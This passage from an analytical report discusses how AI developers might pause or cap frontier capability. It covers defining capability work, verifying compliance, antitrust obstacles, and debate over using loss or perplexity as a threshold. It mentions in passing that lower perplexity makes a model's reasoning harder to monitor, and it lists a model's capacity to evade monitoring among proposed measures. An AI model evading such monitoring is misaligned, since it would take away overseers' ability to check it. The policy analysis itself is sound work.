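His strongest argument for continuing is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. The argument has some force while other developers keep going, since their models will exist whether or not OpenAI stops. It is much weaker against a pause that binds every developer, if each can verify that the others comply.

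Companies have to agree on what they are pausing before anyone can check that they have paused. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety research, product work and outside access. They would count doubtful cases as capability work so that companies gain less by relabelling, and would remove some exemptions if these proved too hard to police. OpenAI's experience in August supports this broad approach, because a rule that covered only Astra would have left most of the computing unrestricted.

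The definition treats work that needs little computing as negligible, which makes checking easier. This exemption is also the riskiest part of the definition for an automated research loop, because agents may find a useful method through many small experiments. Methods from small models often fail on large ones, so the exemption may not matter much yet, but it could matter more as agents improve.

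Verification also conflicts with secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A pause would require similar checks at several rival companies, and each has reason to fear leaks. An auditor could see everything and publish only whether the company had complied, but competitors would then have to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence.

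Better checks on AI companies could make a difference even without a formal pause. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what it knows about its competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it often won't know enough. If outside auditors could show that every close competitor had strong safeguards, Anthropic's promise to match those safeguards would take effect.

Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal whatever the motive, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Companies reduce the legal risk by adopting limits separately, but they may still have to explain why they discussed those limits beforehand. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid the problem, though a national law would not bind developers abroad.

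### Limits on how capable AI may become

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people themselves become more capable.

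The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a company would pass. Those omissions are serious because a threshold far above current models would slow nobody, and an easy test would have much the same effect.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Pachocki had already published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, which is another form of the same measure. Perplexity has an advantage here because lower perplexity tends to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

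Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but considers loss a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, where much of the self-training loop operates.

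Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show that loss can be a poor measure of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

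A company could also change its loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Even if no company did this, each calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. A cap would also make further pretraining less attractive, so companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall ability, a model's capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring the loop, but Anthropic and METR have struggled to estimate it.

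The companies making these proposals all have a great deal to gain from the details. A limit just above the current leader's position would barely constrain the leader at first, while expensive monitoring requirements could keep smaller competitors out. A company can also win trust by asking for rules that it expects no government to pass. These incentives are a good reason to let someone else choose the measurements and set the limits, but they don't justify rejecting the proposals, since OpenAI's pause did delay its own frontier research.
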